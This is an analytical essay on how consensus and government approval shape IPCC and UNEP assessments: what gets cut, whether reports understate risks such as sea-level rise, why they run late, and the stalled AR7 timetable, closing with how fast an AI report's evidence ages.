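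Approval has clearly improved some summaries, however. In Berlin, the authors had replaced median estimates of future warming with a range, and Saint Lucia and Norway persuaded them to restore the medians because policymakers could use them. Half of the eight summaries became easier to read, by a standard measure based on word and sentence length. Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?* quotes Field calling approval "a little jewel", because scientists can test their explanations on the people they are writing for.

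A controversial finding can also survive government approval. The 2013 summary on physical science described a near-linear relationship between total carbon dioxide emissions and warming. This implies a "carbon budget", a limit on how much more people can emit and still stay below a given temperature. China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed the reference to cumulative emissions. According to *Changing climate change*, the chapter's authors had heard that some governments disliked the idea and prepared for resistance as they wrote. The passage was reportedly the last part of the summary that governments approved, and it almost doubled in length.

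### The Global Environment Outlook without a summary

Governments sometimes fail to agree on a summary at all. UNEP published the seventh Global Environment Outlook in December 2025 without an agreed summary for policymakers, the first time this had happened, as AFP reported in the Taipei Times (2025). Governments had spent five days on the summary that October but did not reach the consensus needed to approve it. Saudi Arabia and the United States were among the countries that opposed wording on phasing out fossil fuels, according to DK Havenergi, which cites a document seen by AFP.

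The United States did not attend the meeting in person. Robert Watson, who co-chaired the report, told the BBC that American officials joined by teleconference at the very end and said they could not agree with most of it. The Energy Mix's *U.S., Other Petrostates ‘Hijack the Process’, Derail Consensus on UN Environment Report* (2026) quotes him as saying that "a small number of countries basically just hijacked the process". Watson was hardly neutral, but the document seen by AFP supports part of his account.

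Power Shift Africa's *EXPOSED* reports that the authors refused to "water down or change their findings". UNEP released the full report without the governments' endorsement. UNEP's head, Inger Andersen, called the outcome regrettable but said the report's integrity was not in doubt.

A veto usually works as a threat. In Berlin, authors and other delegations accepted heavy cuts because they might otherwise have had no summary. A similar deal was probably impossible for the Outlook, because removing a few paragraphs would not have satisfied a government that rejected most of the report. Under a consensus rule, such a government can block the summary without helping to write it.

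The governments that vetoed the summary could not change the full report or stop its publication, and they gave up their chance to influence a summary. The veto mainly hurt officials who wanted a short agreed text, including those from countries that had been ready to approve one. A rule that let the other governments approve a summary and record the objections would have given these officials a short text, but without every government's agreement.

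### Which findings are most exposed

In the IPCC cases, governments changed what the summaries covered far more than they changed the accuracy of what remained. Findings that help one country argue that another should do more are most at risk of being cut.

Comparisons between countries are the clearest example, and rich countries block them too. In Berlin, China wanted to restore a sentence from an earlier draft stating that emissions embodied in infrastructure were more than five times higher per person in industrialised countries than in developing ones. The United States, Britain and the Netherlands opposed this, and the sentence stayed out. Germany also failed to restore a statement that ten countries produced about 70% of carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and industry.

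Assessments of existing treaties are also vulnerable to changes, because the people approving them may have negotiated the treaties. Findings about fossil fuels are vulnerable too. The Berlin draft said that reducing fossil fuel subsidies could cut emissions while making society better off overall. After Saudi Arabia objected, the main finding was broadened to cover subsidies for activities that affect emissions in various sectors. A separate sentence on fossil fuel subsidies remained, but without the word "significant".

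Governments changed how the findings on finance were presented but did not remove the main figures. Venezuela, China and others wanted to delete an estimate that $343–385 billion a year was flowing into climate projects worldwide, because governments had never agreed on what counts as climate finance. The authors dropped the label "total climate finance" and attributed the figure to "published assessments", but kept the number. Peru then had the years added to a related estimate of public money going to developing countries, which made that estimate more useful.

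Governments are least likely to change observations of the physical climate, such as how much the planet has warmed, and lists of examples that can grow to include something for everyone. Delegates approved the three long tables in the impacts summary relatively quickly. Governments are more likely to change a physical finding when it suggests a limit on emissions, as the carbon budget does, and warnings about unlikely but severe outcomes may be easy to delete. In Berlin, China suggested deleting a statement that "higher temperatures cannot be excluded" because of uncertainty about how the climate responds. The other delegates agreed.

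## Whether the search for agreement makes reports understate

Governments can weaken a summary, but many critics of consensus argue that a panel of scientists working alone would also say less than the evidence warrants. They offer three explanations. The decision rule may let the most reluctant member decide how strong a sentence can be. Scientists may avoid alarming claims because their profession teaches restraint. Governments may press scientists to soften the text, or scientists may soften it because they expect governments to object.

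Each explanation suggests a different remedy. Dropping the unanimity requirement would do little if every member were too cautious to begin with. Ending governments' control over the text would do little to restore findings that the authors had already left out.

### What unanimity does to a sentence

A small calculation shows how much the rule could matter. Suppose a panel is deciding how strongly to word a warning, on a scale from 0 (no warning) to 100 (the strongest wording anyone might propose). Each member would accept any wording up to some limit. The members' limits are independent, and each is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100.

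Under unanimity, the panel can go no further than the lowest limit. With n members, the limits divide the scale into n + 1 gaps of equal average length. The lowest limit lies at the end of the first gap, so its average value is 100/(n + 1). Under a two-thirds rule, the panel can ignore the most reluctant third of its members, and under a majority rule, almost half.

| Members | Unanimity | Two-thirds | Majority |
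|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17 | 33 | 50 |
| 20 | 5 | 33 | 48 |
| 40 | 2.4 | 34 | 49 |

Adding members weakens the text when a panel requires unanimity but hardly affects it under the other two rules. A panel of 40 that required unanimity would publish almost nothing.

Real panels do much better than this. Their members have read the same studies, so their limits are usually close together. If all 40 limits lay between 60 and 80, unanimity would give a wording just above 60. Members also persuade each other, which can raise the lowest limit. And a member who holds up a sentence has to argue with colleagues who want to finish, which discourages objections. If members objected only once the wording was 20 points above their limits, the panel of 40 in the table would reach about 22 instead of 2.4.

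Like the earlier example of the nine experts, the calculation also assumes that everyone will accept a weaker wording. If each member instead accepts only wordings within 20 points of her own view, a panel of five will usually find none that all of them accept, because its lowest and highest views are on average 67 points apart. Whether the panel then drops the sentence or widens the range, readers learn less, but the text isn't biased toward understatement or overstatement.

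Unanimity also weakens reassuring claims. If a food safety committee had to agree on how confidently to call an additive safe, the member least convinced of its safety would set the wording, and the report would sound more worrying than most members thought it should. So requiring unanimity can explain why agreed statements are weak, but not why they would understate danger in particular. That would happen only if members were more willing to sign a text that was not alarming enough than one that was too alarming.

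### The missing ice

The critics' main example is the 2007 sea-level range that Oppenheimer and his co-authors complained about. The West Antarctic Ice Sheet holds enough ice to raise sea levels by about five metres. Much of it rests on ground far below sea level, and scientists have worried for decades that it could slide into the ocean quickly. In 2001, the IPCC's Third Assessment Report called a substantial loss "very unlikely during the 21st century" and estimated that the ice sheet could add up to three metres over the next thousand years.

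New observations then undermined the models behind this view. *Discerning Experts* describes how several floating ice shelves around the Antarctic Peninsula broke up and the glaciers behind one of them flowed faster towards the sea. Satellite data suggested that Antarctica as a whole was losing ice, whereas the models had shown it gaining ice. Some experts thought this was a temporary fluctuation, but many others began to reconsider.

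*Climate change prediction* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013) lists four options the panel had for its 2007 report. It could use the existing models and warn readers about their limits. It could estimate the ice sheets' contribution with several simpler methods and publish all the results, but that research was just emerging and had not been peer reviewed. It could present its total for sea-level rise as a probable lower bound. Or it could add up what it knew how to calculate, such as the expansion of warming seawater and the melting of mountain glaciers, and assume that ice would keep flowing into the sea at its recent rate.

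They chose the last option and arrived at a range of 18 to 59 cm by the end of the century. They labelled this in their table as a "model-based range excluding future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow". They added in the text that the upper end would be 10 to 20 cm higher if ice flow increased in proportion to warming, and that they could not exclude larger values.

Many readers remembered only the numbers. A climate scientist interviewed in IEEE Spectrum's *climate scientist questions consensus process* complained that Bjørn Lomborg, a critic of climate policy, was using the range to argue that sea-level rise was not a serious problem. Some journalists compared 59 cm with the 2001 report's upper figure of 88 cm and concluded that the IPCC had become less worried. RealClimate (2007), a blog written by climate scientists, objected that the older figure had included uncertainty about ice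 flow and the newer one did not. RealClimate seems to have been wrong about the older figure, because a caption in the 2001 summary says that its range did not allow for changes in ice flow in West Antarctica. Both reports apparently left out the same risk, but by 2007 the authors had much less reason to think it was negligible.

### Who left it out

*The rapid disintegration of projections* (O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer, 2012), based on interviews with participants and IPCC documents, found that the report's authors made this decision, not governments. While writing the report, they judged that experts agreed too little for them to estimate how fast the ice might be lost. Governments may have influenced how the summary presented the range, since the delegates who met in Paris in January 2007 to approve it formed a contact group on the temperature and sea-level projections. But the chapters,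 which governments do not edit, also lacked the estimate.

None of the interviewees mentioned pressure to reach a consensus. This counts against the simplest version of the critics' argument, in which a few reluctant members talk the others down to a low number. The 2007 case looks more like a panel leaving out a sentence because its members can't agree on the wording. O'Reilly and colleagues accept that the report's authors may have been right not to force an agreement, but point out that the authors could have published the range of estimates and said that they disagreed.

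The way the IPCC organised the work made this harder. Sea level had previously had its own chapter, but in 2007 the IPCC split it among four chapters, on ice, oceans, past climates and projections, so no single team was responsible for the whole subject. In *Assessing Assessments*, an early summary of the research, O’Reilly (2009) also blames the composition of the writing teams, the methods they used to calculate uncertainty, and the new data.

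Other teams working on the same assessment handled uncertainty differently. The team that assessed climate sensitivity, the eventual warming caused by doubling the carbon dioxide in the air, showed the full spread of estimates. The volume on impacts even gave a long-term figure for the ice. It stated with medium confidence that warming of 1–4°C would melt part of the Greenland ice sheet, and possibly of the West Antarctic one, over centuries to millennia, raising the sea by 4–6 metres or more (IPCC, 2007). These teams all worked under the same consensus rule, so the rule alone can't explain why one published a number and another did not.

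People still disagree about whether the sea-level authors were too cautious. According to O'Reilly, many participants thought it brave to leave the ice out, while others considered it a serious error. Three of the scientists involved said in later interviews that the decision was the best judgement possible at the time. *The Limits of Consensus*, by Oppenheimer and others, blamed a premature drive for consensus, but a letter summarised in India Environment Portal's *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008) called this misleading. In *On the rapid disintegration of projections* (2012), the climate scientist Judith Curry, a frequent critic of the IPCC, argued that the authors had been overconfident in 2001 and had then failed to explain in 2007 why they knew less than before.

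RealClimate (2010) estimated what the upper figure for sea-level rise should have been. Extending it to 2100 and to the highest warming the report considered raises it from 59 to 79 cm. Adding 50%, because the models had underestimated past sea-level rise by about that much, gives 119 cm. The first two corrections only change the period and warming covered, but the third assumes that the models will keep underestimating the rise by the same proportion for a century.

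The IPCC raised its estimate of sea-level rise by about 60% in its next assessment, partly because it included Antarctic ice flow for the first time. The later team had better models and more observations, so the increase doesn't prove that the 2007 team should have known better in 2006. But the 2007 team did know that its range excluded a process that might add a lot to it, and still put 59 cm at the top of the range in the table that readers were most likely to quote. The caveats were accurate, but 59 cm was an understatement for any reader who took it as a ceiling, and the team could have foreseen that many would.

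### Least drama

Brysse and colleagues think the sea-level decision was part of a wider habit, which they call "erring on the side of least drama". Scientists value restraint and objectivity, so a dramatic conclusion feels unscientific to them because it provokes emotion, and they demand more evidence for it than for a less dramatic one.

The climate scientist James Hansen had already complained of "scientific reticence", which he attributed partly to scientists' wish not to be caught saying something wrong. Brysse and colleagues answer that someone who only wanted to avoid mistakes would be as afraid of guessing too low as too high. They think scientists are more afraid of raising a false alarm than of understating a danger.

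Brysse and colleagues give a good example of why scientists might understate a danger. In January 1992, NASA scientists found very high levels of a destructive form of chlorine over the Arctic, and in February they warned that an ozone hole could open there that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected, so the clouds on which the main ozone-destroying reactions take place did not form, and no hole opened. The *Washington Times* accused NASA of crying wolf for ideological reasons. A NASA spokesman said the agency would put out no more press releases "until we have a complete story to tell". Brysse and colleagues know of no comparable case in which environmentalists attacked scientists for understating a danger. Environmental groups did complain about the 2007 sea-level figures, but much more politely.

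They argue that political attacks can't be the whole explanation, because scientists resist dramatic claims even where no policy is at stake. In the 1980s, many geologists were reluctant to believe that a meteorite had wiped out the dinosaurs, and one palaeontologist described his colleagues' preference for the explanation with "minimum astonishment". Standard statistical practice also favours caution. A researcher who requires 95% confidence before reporting an effect limits false alarms but accepts missing some real effects.

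To show understatement, one also needs evidence that reports were milder than what scientists privately believed. Jonathan Shanklin, who helped to discover the Antarctic ozone hole, suggested in an interview that scientists' best guesses for many of the IPCC's scenarios had been more severe than those in the report. Neil Harris, an ozone chemist who contributed to two IPCC assessments, thought that each report had underemphasised the more extreme possibilities. He believed this was partly because the attacks on Ben Santer after the 1995 report had made later authors more careful. But these are two people's impressions, and nobody had recorded the scientists' private estimates at the time and compared them with the published ones.

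RealClimate (2019) was not convinced by the theory and argued that the examples show a bias towards quantitative reasoning. This explanation fits the sea-level case at least as well, because the panel left out what it could not calculate.

The two theories differ when a process that is hard to quantify would improve the outlook. An author who trusts only numbers would still leave it out, making her report too pessimistic, while an author who avoids drama would be willing to include it. The IPCC's cost estimates were probably too high because they left out technical progress, which is what a preference for numbers would produce. Neither theory easily explains the claim that Himalayan glaciers could vanish by 2035, which was dramatic and had little quantitative support but still got through expert review.

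### Projections and outcomes

If assessments lean towards caution, reality should usually turn out worse than they projected. In a paper published in *Science* as the IPCC released its 2007 summary, Stefan Rahmstorf and colleagues compared the 2001 report's projections with observations. They concluded that earlier projections "have not exaggerated but may in some respects even have underestimated" the change, as quoted in Mongabay's *Global warming report released in Paris* (2007). Rahmstorf and other colleagues repeated the sea-level comparison in 2012 with five more years of data. Skeptical Science, a website that answers common arguments against climate science, reports their result and another on Arctic sea ice.

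| What the comparison covers | Projection | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| Sea level, 1993–2006 | Less than 2 mm a year | 3.3 mm a year |
| Sea level, 1993–2011 | 2.0 mm a year | 3.2 mm a year |
| Global temperature, 16 years from 1990 | A range | A rise of 0.33°C, in the upper part of the range |
| Area of summer sea ice melting in the Arctic, 2007–2009 | The average of the 2007 report's models | About 40% more |

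The two sea-level rows overlap, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than two. Sixteen years is also a short period for judging a temperature projection, because natural variation can hide or exaggerate the trend.

The record looks more mixed when it includes the IPCC's first report, from 1990. Roger Pielke Jr. compared that report and later ones with observations in 2008, and Brysse and colleagues summarise his results. Temperature and sea level had both risen less than the 1990 report's central projection. Temperature was in line with the later reports taken together, but sea level had risen faster than those reports forecast. Pielke noted that the newer predictions were not obviously better than the older ones.

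In a broader test in 2020, Zeke Hausfather and colleagues examined 17 model projections of temperature published between 1970 and 2007, including those in the IPCC's first four assessments. Ten were consistent with the warming that followed. The number rose to 14 once the researchers allowed for differences between the emissions and other influences the modellers had assumed and those that occurred.

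A general bias towards caution should have made the temperature projections too low as well, but it did not. This seems to be because temperature projections come fairly directly from models, which leaves a panel little to negotiate. Understatement would then be a risk mainly where the models are poor and experts have to rely on judgement, which is a narrower claim than the critics make. However, those may be the questions on which governments most need a panel, since they could read a well-tested model's results without one.

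Brysse and colleagues call their examples a small part of all climate projections and accept that the pattern may have several causes. Their paper shares several authors with *Discerning Experts* and with the study of the 2007 decision, and all three works draw on the same project, so their agreement adds little evidence.

#### What changed by 2021

The IPCC's 2021 report on physical science is some of the best evidence that consensus need not produce understatement. The report narrowed the likely range for climate sensitivity from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, raising the bottom by a full degree and lowering the top by only half a degree. A panel that always preferred the least dramatic option would be unlikely to have cut more from the low end than from the high end.

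The same report warned that, with very high emissions, a sea-level rise approaching two metres by 2100 could not be ruled out. Governments approved this sentence in the summary. The authors had worked under the same rules of consensus and government approval as their predecessors, who omitted this kind of severe outcome in 2007. Jessica O'Reilly and Michael Oppenheimer later studied how the authors drew the curve for this projection. In Princeton University's *New Study Unveils the Human and Scientific Dimensions of IPCC Sea Level*, Oppenheimer says that science and the public benefit when such judgements are made transparently. Years of criticism probably helped to change the IPCC's practice, in which case the criticism is less justified now than it was in 2007.

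Scientists still disagree about how much ice Antarctica will lose. According to *The Ronne Ice Shelf survived the last interglacial*, most models predict that Antarctica will add only a few tens of centimetres to sea level by 2200, even with very high emissions, but one model predicts five metres. *From short-term uncertainties to long-term certainties in the future evolution of the Antarctic Ice Sheet* combines two ice-sheet models and finds the long-term collapse of West Antarctica "virtually certain" if warming is very strong early in this millennium. The IPCC had expressed only low confidence in projections over several centuries. Neither result settles whether the 2007 range will prove too low for 2100.

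### Telling the causes apart

Government influence is the easiest of the three causes to detect, because outsiders can compare what the authors proposed with what the delegates approved. At the 2007 Paris session, described in Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 29 January* (2007), authors and governments both weakened the text, sometimes in the same sentence.

The draft said that human activities had likely contributed at least five times as much to the warming influence on the climate as changes in the sun. Japan asked why the authors had written five and not ten, since their best estimates implied a ratio of more than ten. They answered that they had chosen the lower figure because the measurements were uncertain. China and Saudi Arabia then wanted the comparison deleted, while Britain, France, Germany and others wanted to keep it. They still disagreed late on the last night,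 so the co-chair proposed removing it, and the delegates accepted. The authors had a defensible scientific reason for their caution, but two governments then used the consensus rule to get even the cautious statement removed.

Elsewhere in the session, Canada, Germany and Switzerland wanted to say that warming was accelerating. China, New Zealand and South Africa objected, and the authors sided with them because the apparent acceleration might have been a fluctuation lasting a decade or so. The delegates also agreed to call the warming "unequivocal" rather than "evident", the weaker word.

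Comparing drafts would miss any weakening that authors do in advance because they expect governments to object, as Stavins and his colleagues did when they chose to leave the text deleted in Berlin out of a later summary. It also can't separate the effect of the rule from that of scientists' own restraint. To separate the two, a panel would need to record each member's estimate privately before discussion and publish the estimates anonymously with the final text. The IPCC already asks authors in its guidance to write down their own judgements first, so the main change would be to keep and release them.

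If the agreed sentence were weaker than the median of the members' private estimates, the process of reaching agreement would have weakened it. If the two matched but the outcome was worse, the members would have been too cautious as individuals or all relied on the same faulty model. A single case would prove little, because even a well-judged estimate is sometimes too low, but a few dozen cases might show a pattern.

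A panel could also test the rule directly by giving two groups of authors the same evidence and questions, and requiring unanimity in one group and a two-thirds majority in the other. Some of the questions should have reassuring answers. If the rule causes the understatement, the group that needs unanimity should weaken reassuring answers as much as alarming ones. If professional restraint causes it, both groups should weaken mainly the alarming ones.

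Brysse and colleagues suspect that groups avoid drama more than individuals do. They point out that individual scientists published estimates of sea-level rise as high as two metres soon after the IPCC's 2007 report. But scientists who publish striking estimates under their own names are not a random sample of their field, and may have been more worried than the IPCC's authors from the start.

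## What makes assessments late

Critics say the search for agreement makes reports late as well as timid. Measuring how much of the delay it causes requires dividing the delay into stages. Experts and governments settle a report's scope, and a panel selects its authors. The authors wait for the research they need, write their drafts and answer reviewers. In some bodies, governments then approve a summary. The finished report stays in use until another replaces it, and its evidence ages in the meantime.

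### One report, from scoping to publication

The physical science volume of the IPCC's Sixth Assessment is a good example because the IPCC has published dates for nearly every step. Most are in its *Review and Scoping process of the Working group I contribution* and *AR6 WGI schedule* (2020).

| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Scoping meeting in Addis Ababa | 1–5 May 2017 |
| Governments approve the outline | September 2017 |
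| The IPCC selects the authors | January 2018 |
| Experts review the first draft | 29 April–23 June 2019 |
| Experts and governments review the second draft | 2 March–5 June 2020 |
| Literature cut-off | 31 January 2021 |
| Deadline for the final chapters | 12 March 2021 |
| Deadline for the final draft of the summary | 21 April 2021 |
| Governments comment on the summary | 4 May–20 June 2021 |
| Approval session | 26 July–6 August 2021 |
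| Publication | 9 August 2021 |

The whole process took 51 months. The report had no authors for about the first eight, and the next three years were mostly writing and review.

Authors spent some of that time waiting for other scientists. Modelling centres around the world run a coordinated set of climate experiments for each assessment, and the chapters on projections depend on published papers about the results. Authors also have more to read each time. The *IPCC WGI AR6 Authors Survey Report* (2023), a survey of the people who wrote this volume, describes the expanding literature and the handling of review comments as parts of an increasing workload. It also lists "author drop-off" among the themes of their answers.

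The literature cut-off is the date after which authors cannot add new research. This volume could cite only papers that journals had accepted by the end of January 2021. A paper accepted that month could easily describe measurements from 2019, so the evidence was somewhat older than the cut-off.

A delay need not make a report's evidence older if the cut-off for new research moves too. The original schedule (IPCC 2018) set the cut-off for 30 September 2020 and the approval session for mid-April 2021. When the pandemic disrupted the authors' work, the IPCC gave reviewers of the second draft almost six more weeks and postponed the cut-off by four months. The report came out nearly four months late, but its evidence was no older on publication than originally planned, because the authors could use research that appeared in the meantime. If the IPCC had kept the September cut-off and lost the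 same four months afterwards, the newest evidence would have been more than ten months old on publication.

### What agreement adds

Governments had to agree on the outline at the start and on the summary at the end. About four months passed between the scoping meeting and the plenary that approved the outline. Another three and a half months passed between the deadline for the summary's final draft and the end of the approval session. Together, these periods make up about a seventh of the 51 months. Government approval probably added less time than this, since a panel without it would still have to settle an outline and check its final text.

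The authors also had to agree among themselves while they were drafting, and nobody recorded how long that took. But they had so many papers to assess and review comments to answer that the work would have been slow even if they had agreed on everything.

Approval accounts for much more of the time between the cut-off and publication. The final chapters were due six weeks after the cut-off, and the report appeared five months after that. Most of those five months were spent finishing the summary, collecting governments' comments and holding the approval session. The assessment's other two volumes had a similar gap. According to the IPCC's *Sixth Assessment Report Fact Sheet* (2021), their cut-offs were in September and October 2021, and their approval sessions were planned for the following February and March.

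The evidence in an IPCC report ages mostly after publication. Governments are now considering schedules that would replace the 2021 volume in April or May 2028. If the new volume appears in May, the newest research in the old one will be 87 months old, and only about six of those months came before publication. Ending line-by-line approval might have saved three or four months.

So the interval between reports delays assessments far more than the approval session does. But governments also set the interval by consensus, and they have been unable to agree on the next one.

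### Six sessions without a timetable

The IPCC began its seventh assessment cycle in July 2023. Climate Analytics (2025), a climate research institute that favours earlier dates, says adopting the timetable is normally "a procedural matter which governments do not negotiate". This time, governments discussed it at six sessions between January 2024 and October 2026 without reaching agreement. *Progress with the timeline of the Seventh Assessment Report (AR7)* (2026) gives the IPCC's account of the dispute up to March 2026.

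Governments decided in Istanbul in January 2024 to produce the usual three volumes, followed by a synthesis report by late 2029. They asked the IPCC's bureau to propose a month for each volume. In Sofia that summer, the working groups' co-chairs suggested publishing all three between May and August 2028. Delegates disagreed about whether the IPCC should time its reports to fit the UN climate treaty's calendar, and postponed the decision.

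The next session, in Hangzhou in February 2025, ended more than 30 hours late, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–28 February 2025* (2025). Delegates agreed on the outlines of the three volumes. An informal group produced two timetables, one close to the co-chairs' plan and one that ran into early 2029. Delegates could not choose between them but let the working groups start anyway. The IPCC selected authors that August, and governments have since authorised the authors' meetings one year at a time.

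In Lima in October 2025, the co-chairs offered a longer timetable as a compromise, but some delegations still found it too tight and complained that governments would have to handle several reviews at once. The co-chairs then drew up a chart of the milestones, and supporters of a longer timetable thought it proved their point. Britain, Norway, Antigua and Barbuda and others called the chart confusing and accused them of micromanagement, according to the Third World Network, an advocacy group focused on developing countries. Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is ‘unprecedented’ in IPCC history* (2025) describes how routine matters had become contentious too.

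The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, then left the timetable off the provisional agenda for Bangkok in March 2026, arguing that it would be risky to negotiate before governments had enough information. Saudi Arabia objected that the timetable was a "substantive" issue, which governments had to decide by consensus, and that planning one year at a time was harming the quality of the work. Algeria, China, India, Kenya and others also wanted to discuss it, and governments put it back on the agenda. Some of the countries that critics accuse of stalling were among those that insisted on discussing the timetable, but they may not have wanted a quick decision, because a country that insists on consensus also keeps its veto.

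Some were calling the October 2026 session in Addis Ababa the last chance. Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, reports for the Third World Network that a contact group on the timetable formed only on the second day. The group had seven proposals by the fourth of the five scheduled days, and then reduced them to four.

| Option | Physical science | Impacts and adaptation | Cutting emissions | Volumes out by the end of 2028 |
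|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 | All three |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 | Two |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 | One |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 | All three |

The talks ran past their scheduled end, and some small delegations had to leave. Skea suspended the session on the Friday evening without a decision on the timetable or the budget. He called the meeting a "profound disappointment", Carbon Brief reports.

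### For 2028

The governments that want all three volumes in 2028 want them for the Paris Agreement's second global stocktake, which ends at a UN climate summit late that year and is supposed to guide countries' next emissions targets. The European Union and small island states argued for going ahead without delay. The group of least developed countries said after Addis Ababa that further delay could keep the latest science out of the stocktake. Either Option 1, which the co-chairs had already proposed in Lima, or Option 4 could give these governments what they want.

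Missing the 2028 stocktake could have serious consequences, because the next one ends in 2033. A report on adaptation published in April 2029 would be four years old by then, and countries would have based the targets they set after 2028 on the assessment published in 2022.

But an earlier timetable would help less than its supporters suggest. The technical phase of the stocktake, in which experts and governments examine the evidence, finishes in June 2028. Under all four options, only the physical science volume would be ready by then. Antigua and Barbuda proposed publishing all three volumes between February and April 2028, in time for the June deadline, but this wasn't among the final options. Under Options 1 and 4, the volumes on impacts and on cutting emissions would arrive too late for the technical review but in time for the political decisions, so negotiators could still quote them.

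### For 2029

Saudi Arabia and India provided the basis for Option 3, and Russia called it "the ideal one". Asianet Newsable's *Deadlock Over Climate Science Schedule Raises Fresh Questions* (2026), citing the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, also lists Iran, Iraq, Algeria, Syria and Belarus among the countries that wanted the last two volumes in 2029.

Their main argument is fairness. Governments and scientists in poorer countries have fewer people to read thousands of pages, and they suffer most when reviews overlap. India said its concerns were "not mechanical or logistical" but about whether developing countries' scientists could take part meaningfully. It also argued that the IPCC exists to inform the world about climate change, not to serve one diplomatic process. Kenya also stressed participation and, according to Europa Press' *El IPCC sigue sin acordar el calendario de trabajo* (2026),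 asked for more time and resources at the UN climate summit in November 2026, with support from China.

The new timetable is tighter. In the Sixth Assessment, the physical science authors were supposed to have 39 months between their selection and the approval session, and the pandemic gave them a few more. Their successors would have 33 if governments approve the volume in May 2028. Saudi Arabia and India accept that date, however. They most want to postpone the volume on how to cut emissions, even though its authors would have more time, 37 months under Option 1.

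The argument about overlapping reviews is stronger, because Option 1 would give governments three summaries to approve in about four months. But the IPCC recently planned a crowded schedule too, with the approval sessions for the last two volumes of the Sixth Assessment only five weeks apart, although the pandemic had disrupted that timetable. Skea also said in Lima that he was "struggling to understand" the complaint about overlaps, since experts, not governments, review the first drafts.

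Option 3 would leave the synthesis report short of time. Governments want it by late 2029, and its authors would get the last volume in July. The previous synthesis report was approved about a year after the last volume.

*Holding climate science hostage* (2026), an opinion piece in Bianet by a veteran IPCC contributor, accuses several governments of "weaponizing UN consensus rules". The oil exporters may want the findings on emissions to miss the stocktake. The choice of which volumes to postpone fits that motive, but it also fits a sincere wish to spread out the reviews. The motive also doesn't explain Kenya's position well, because Kenya doesn't depend on oil exports.

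Zambia thought the IPCC could finish in time for the stocktake and still protect developing countries' participation by avoiding overlapping reviews and giving those countries more support. Guinea, Tanzania and the Democratic Republic of the Congo took similar positions. Zambia's proposal offers a way to test the fairness argument, because a government concerned only about participation should be willing to negotiate on those terms.

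### The resumed session

Governments met again online from 1 December 2026 until the early hours of 4 December. They agreed on a budget for 2027, without which the IPCC's work might have stopped at the end of the month. They postponed talks on the timetable to their next in-person meeting, in Singapore in March 2027. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) quotes the IPCC's announcement that it could "continue its work on all planned products".

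Robert Vautard, a co-chair of the working group on physical science, told Le Figaro that the press release was "optimistic", even "misleading", because the work would continue "under very difficult conditions". Governments had also put off funding some of the meetings the authors need, according to UA.News' *Климатическая группа ООН отложила финансирование ключевых встреч*, which summarises a Climate Home News report.

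The postponement matters because Skea had said in April that the IPCC could publish all the volumes by the end of 2028 only if governments decided before the end of 2026. There may be a little more room than he suggested, since a chair trying to get an agreement has reasons to set a firm deadline. But each postponement makes Options 1 and 4 harder to carry out, while Option 3 stays feasible. The session can delete a sentence that governments can't agree on, but when they can't agree on a date, the authors lose time and the governments that want a later report get part of what they asked for without persuading anyone.

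### Ways round the delay

The IPCC anticipated this conflict, and in 2017 it considered how to fit its cycle of about seven years to a stocktake every five. It could shorten the cycle to five years, lengthen it to ten with an update in the middle, or keep the seven-year cycle and publish special reports for the stocktake. The group that studied the question deadlocked and recommended none of these options.

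The IPCC already used special reports to answer narrower questions sooner. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement in December 2015, they asked the IPCC for one on 1.5°C of warming. The IPCC's *Strategic Planning Schedule AR6* (2017) lists a planning meeting of experts in August 2016 and governments' approval of the outline that October. Reviewers had a first draft by October 2017, according to Future Earth's *Report on IPCC plenary and the sixth assessment cycle* (2017). Governments approved the summary in October 2018, 26 months after the planning meeting, while the physical science volume took nearly twice as long.

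The 1.5°C report was faster mainly because it covered less. The IPCC kept every step, including having governments approve the outline and negotiate the summary line by line. Special reports draw on the same authors, reviewers and delegates as the main assessment, so producing them more often could delay the full reports.

Special reports aren't always so quick. Governments agreed on the outline of one about cities in August 2024 and are due to consider the finished report in March 2027, 31 months later. The same stage took 24 months for the 1.5°C report. But governments did agree on a date for the cities report during the years when they could not agree on dates for the main volumes. This suggests that the main timetable was so contentious because of its link to the stocktake.

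Scientists can also publish updates without government approval. Since 2023, a large team led by Piers Forster of the University of Leeds has produced the Indicators of Global Climate Change, a yearly update of key figures from the Sixth Assessment. The team follows the IPCC's methods as closely as it can and publishes in a peer-reviewed journal.

The first update showed how quickly an important estimate can go out of date. The IPCC's 2021 report had estimated that, from the start of 2020, people could emit another 500 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and still have an even chance of keeping warming to 1.5°C. Forster's team estimated that about 250 billion tonnes remained at the start of 2023. Roughly half of the fall came from three years of emissions, and the rest mainly from revised estimates.

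The yearly indicators are narrower than a full IPCC assessment and lack its official status. They cover quantities that scientists can recalculate with an agreed method, such as emissions, warming and the carbon budget. They don't cover which adaptation policies work or how a treaty is doing, because judging that would require a new reading of the literature and probably new arguments. No government has accepted their wording, so negotiators can ignore them more easily than an approved summary. They also depend on the slower assessments, because the team can update the figures quickly only after hundreds of IPCC authors have settled how to calculate them.

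### What age costs an AI report

The planet is warming by about a quarter of a degree per decade, so a seven-year-old report misses less than 0.2°C of warming. AI changes much faster. The UN AI panel's 2026 report cites a study in which the length of the software tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long they would take a skilled person, doubles every four to seven months.

A report's evidence is oldest on the day the next report appears. Its age is then the time between the literature cut-off and publication, plus the time the report has been in use. With a two-month gap and a year in use, the evidence is 14 months old. In that time, the length of tasks grows fourfold if it doubles every seven months, and about elevenfold if it doubles every four. In general, the growth factor is 2 to the power of the age divided by the doubling time.

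| Months from cut-off to publication | Months in use | Age at replacement | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5 months | 1.6 to 2.4 times |
| 2 | 6 | 8 months | 2.2 to 4 times |
| 2 | 12 | 14 months | 4 to 11 times |
| 6 | 12 | 18 months | 6 to 23 times |

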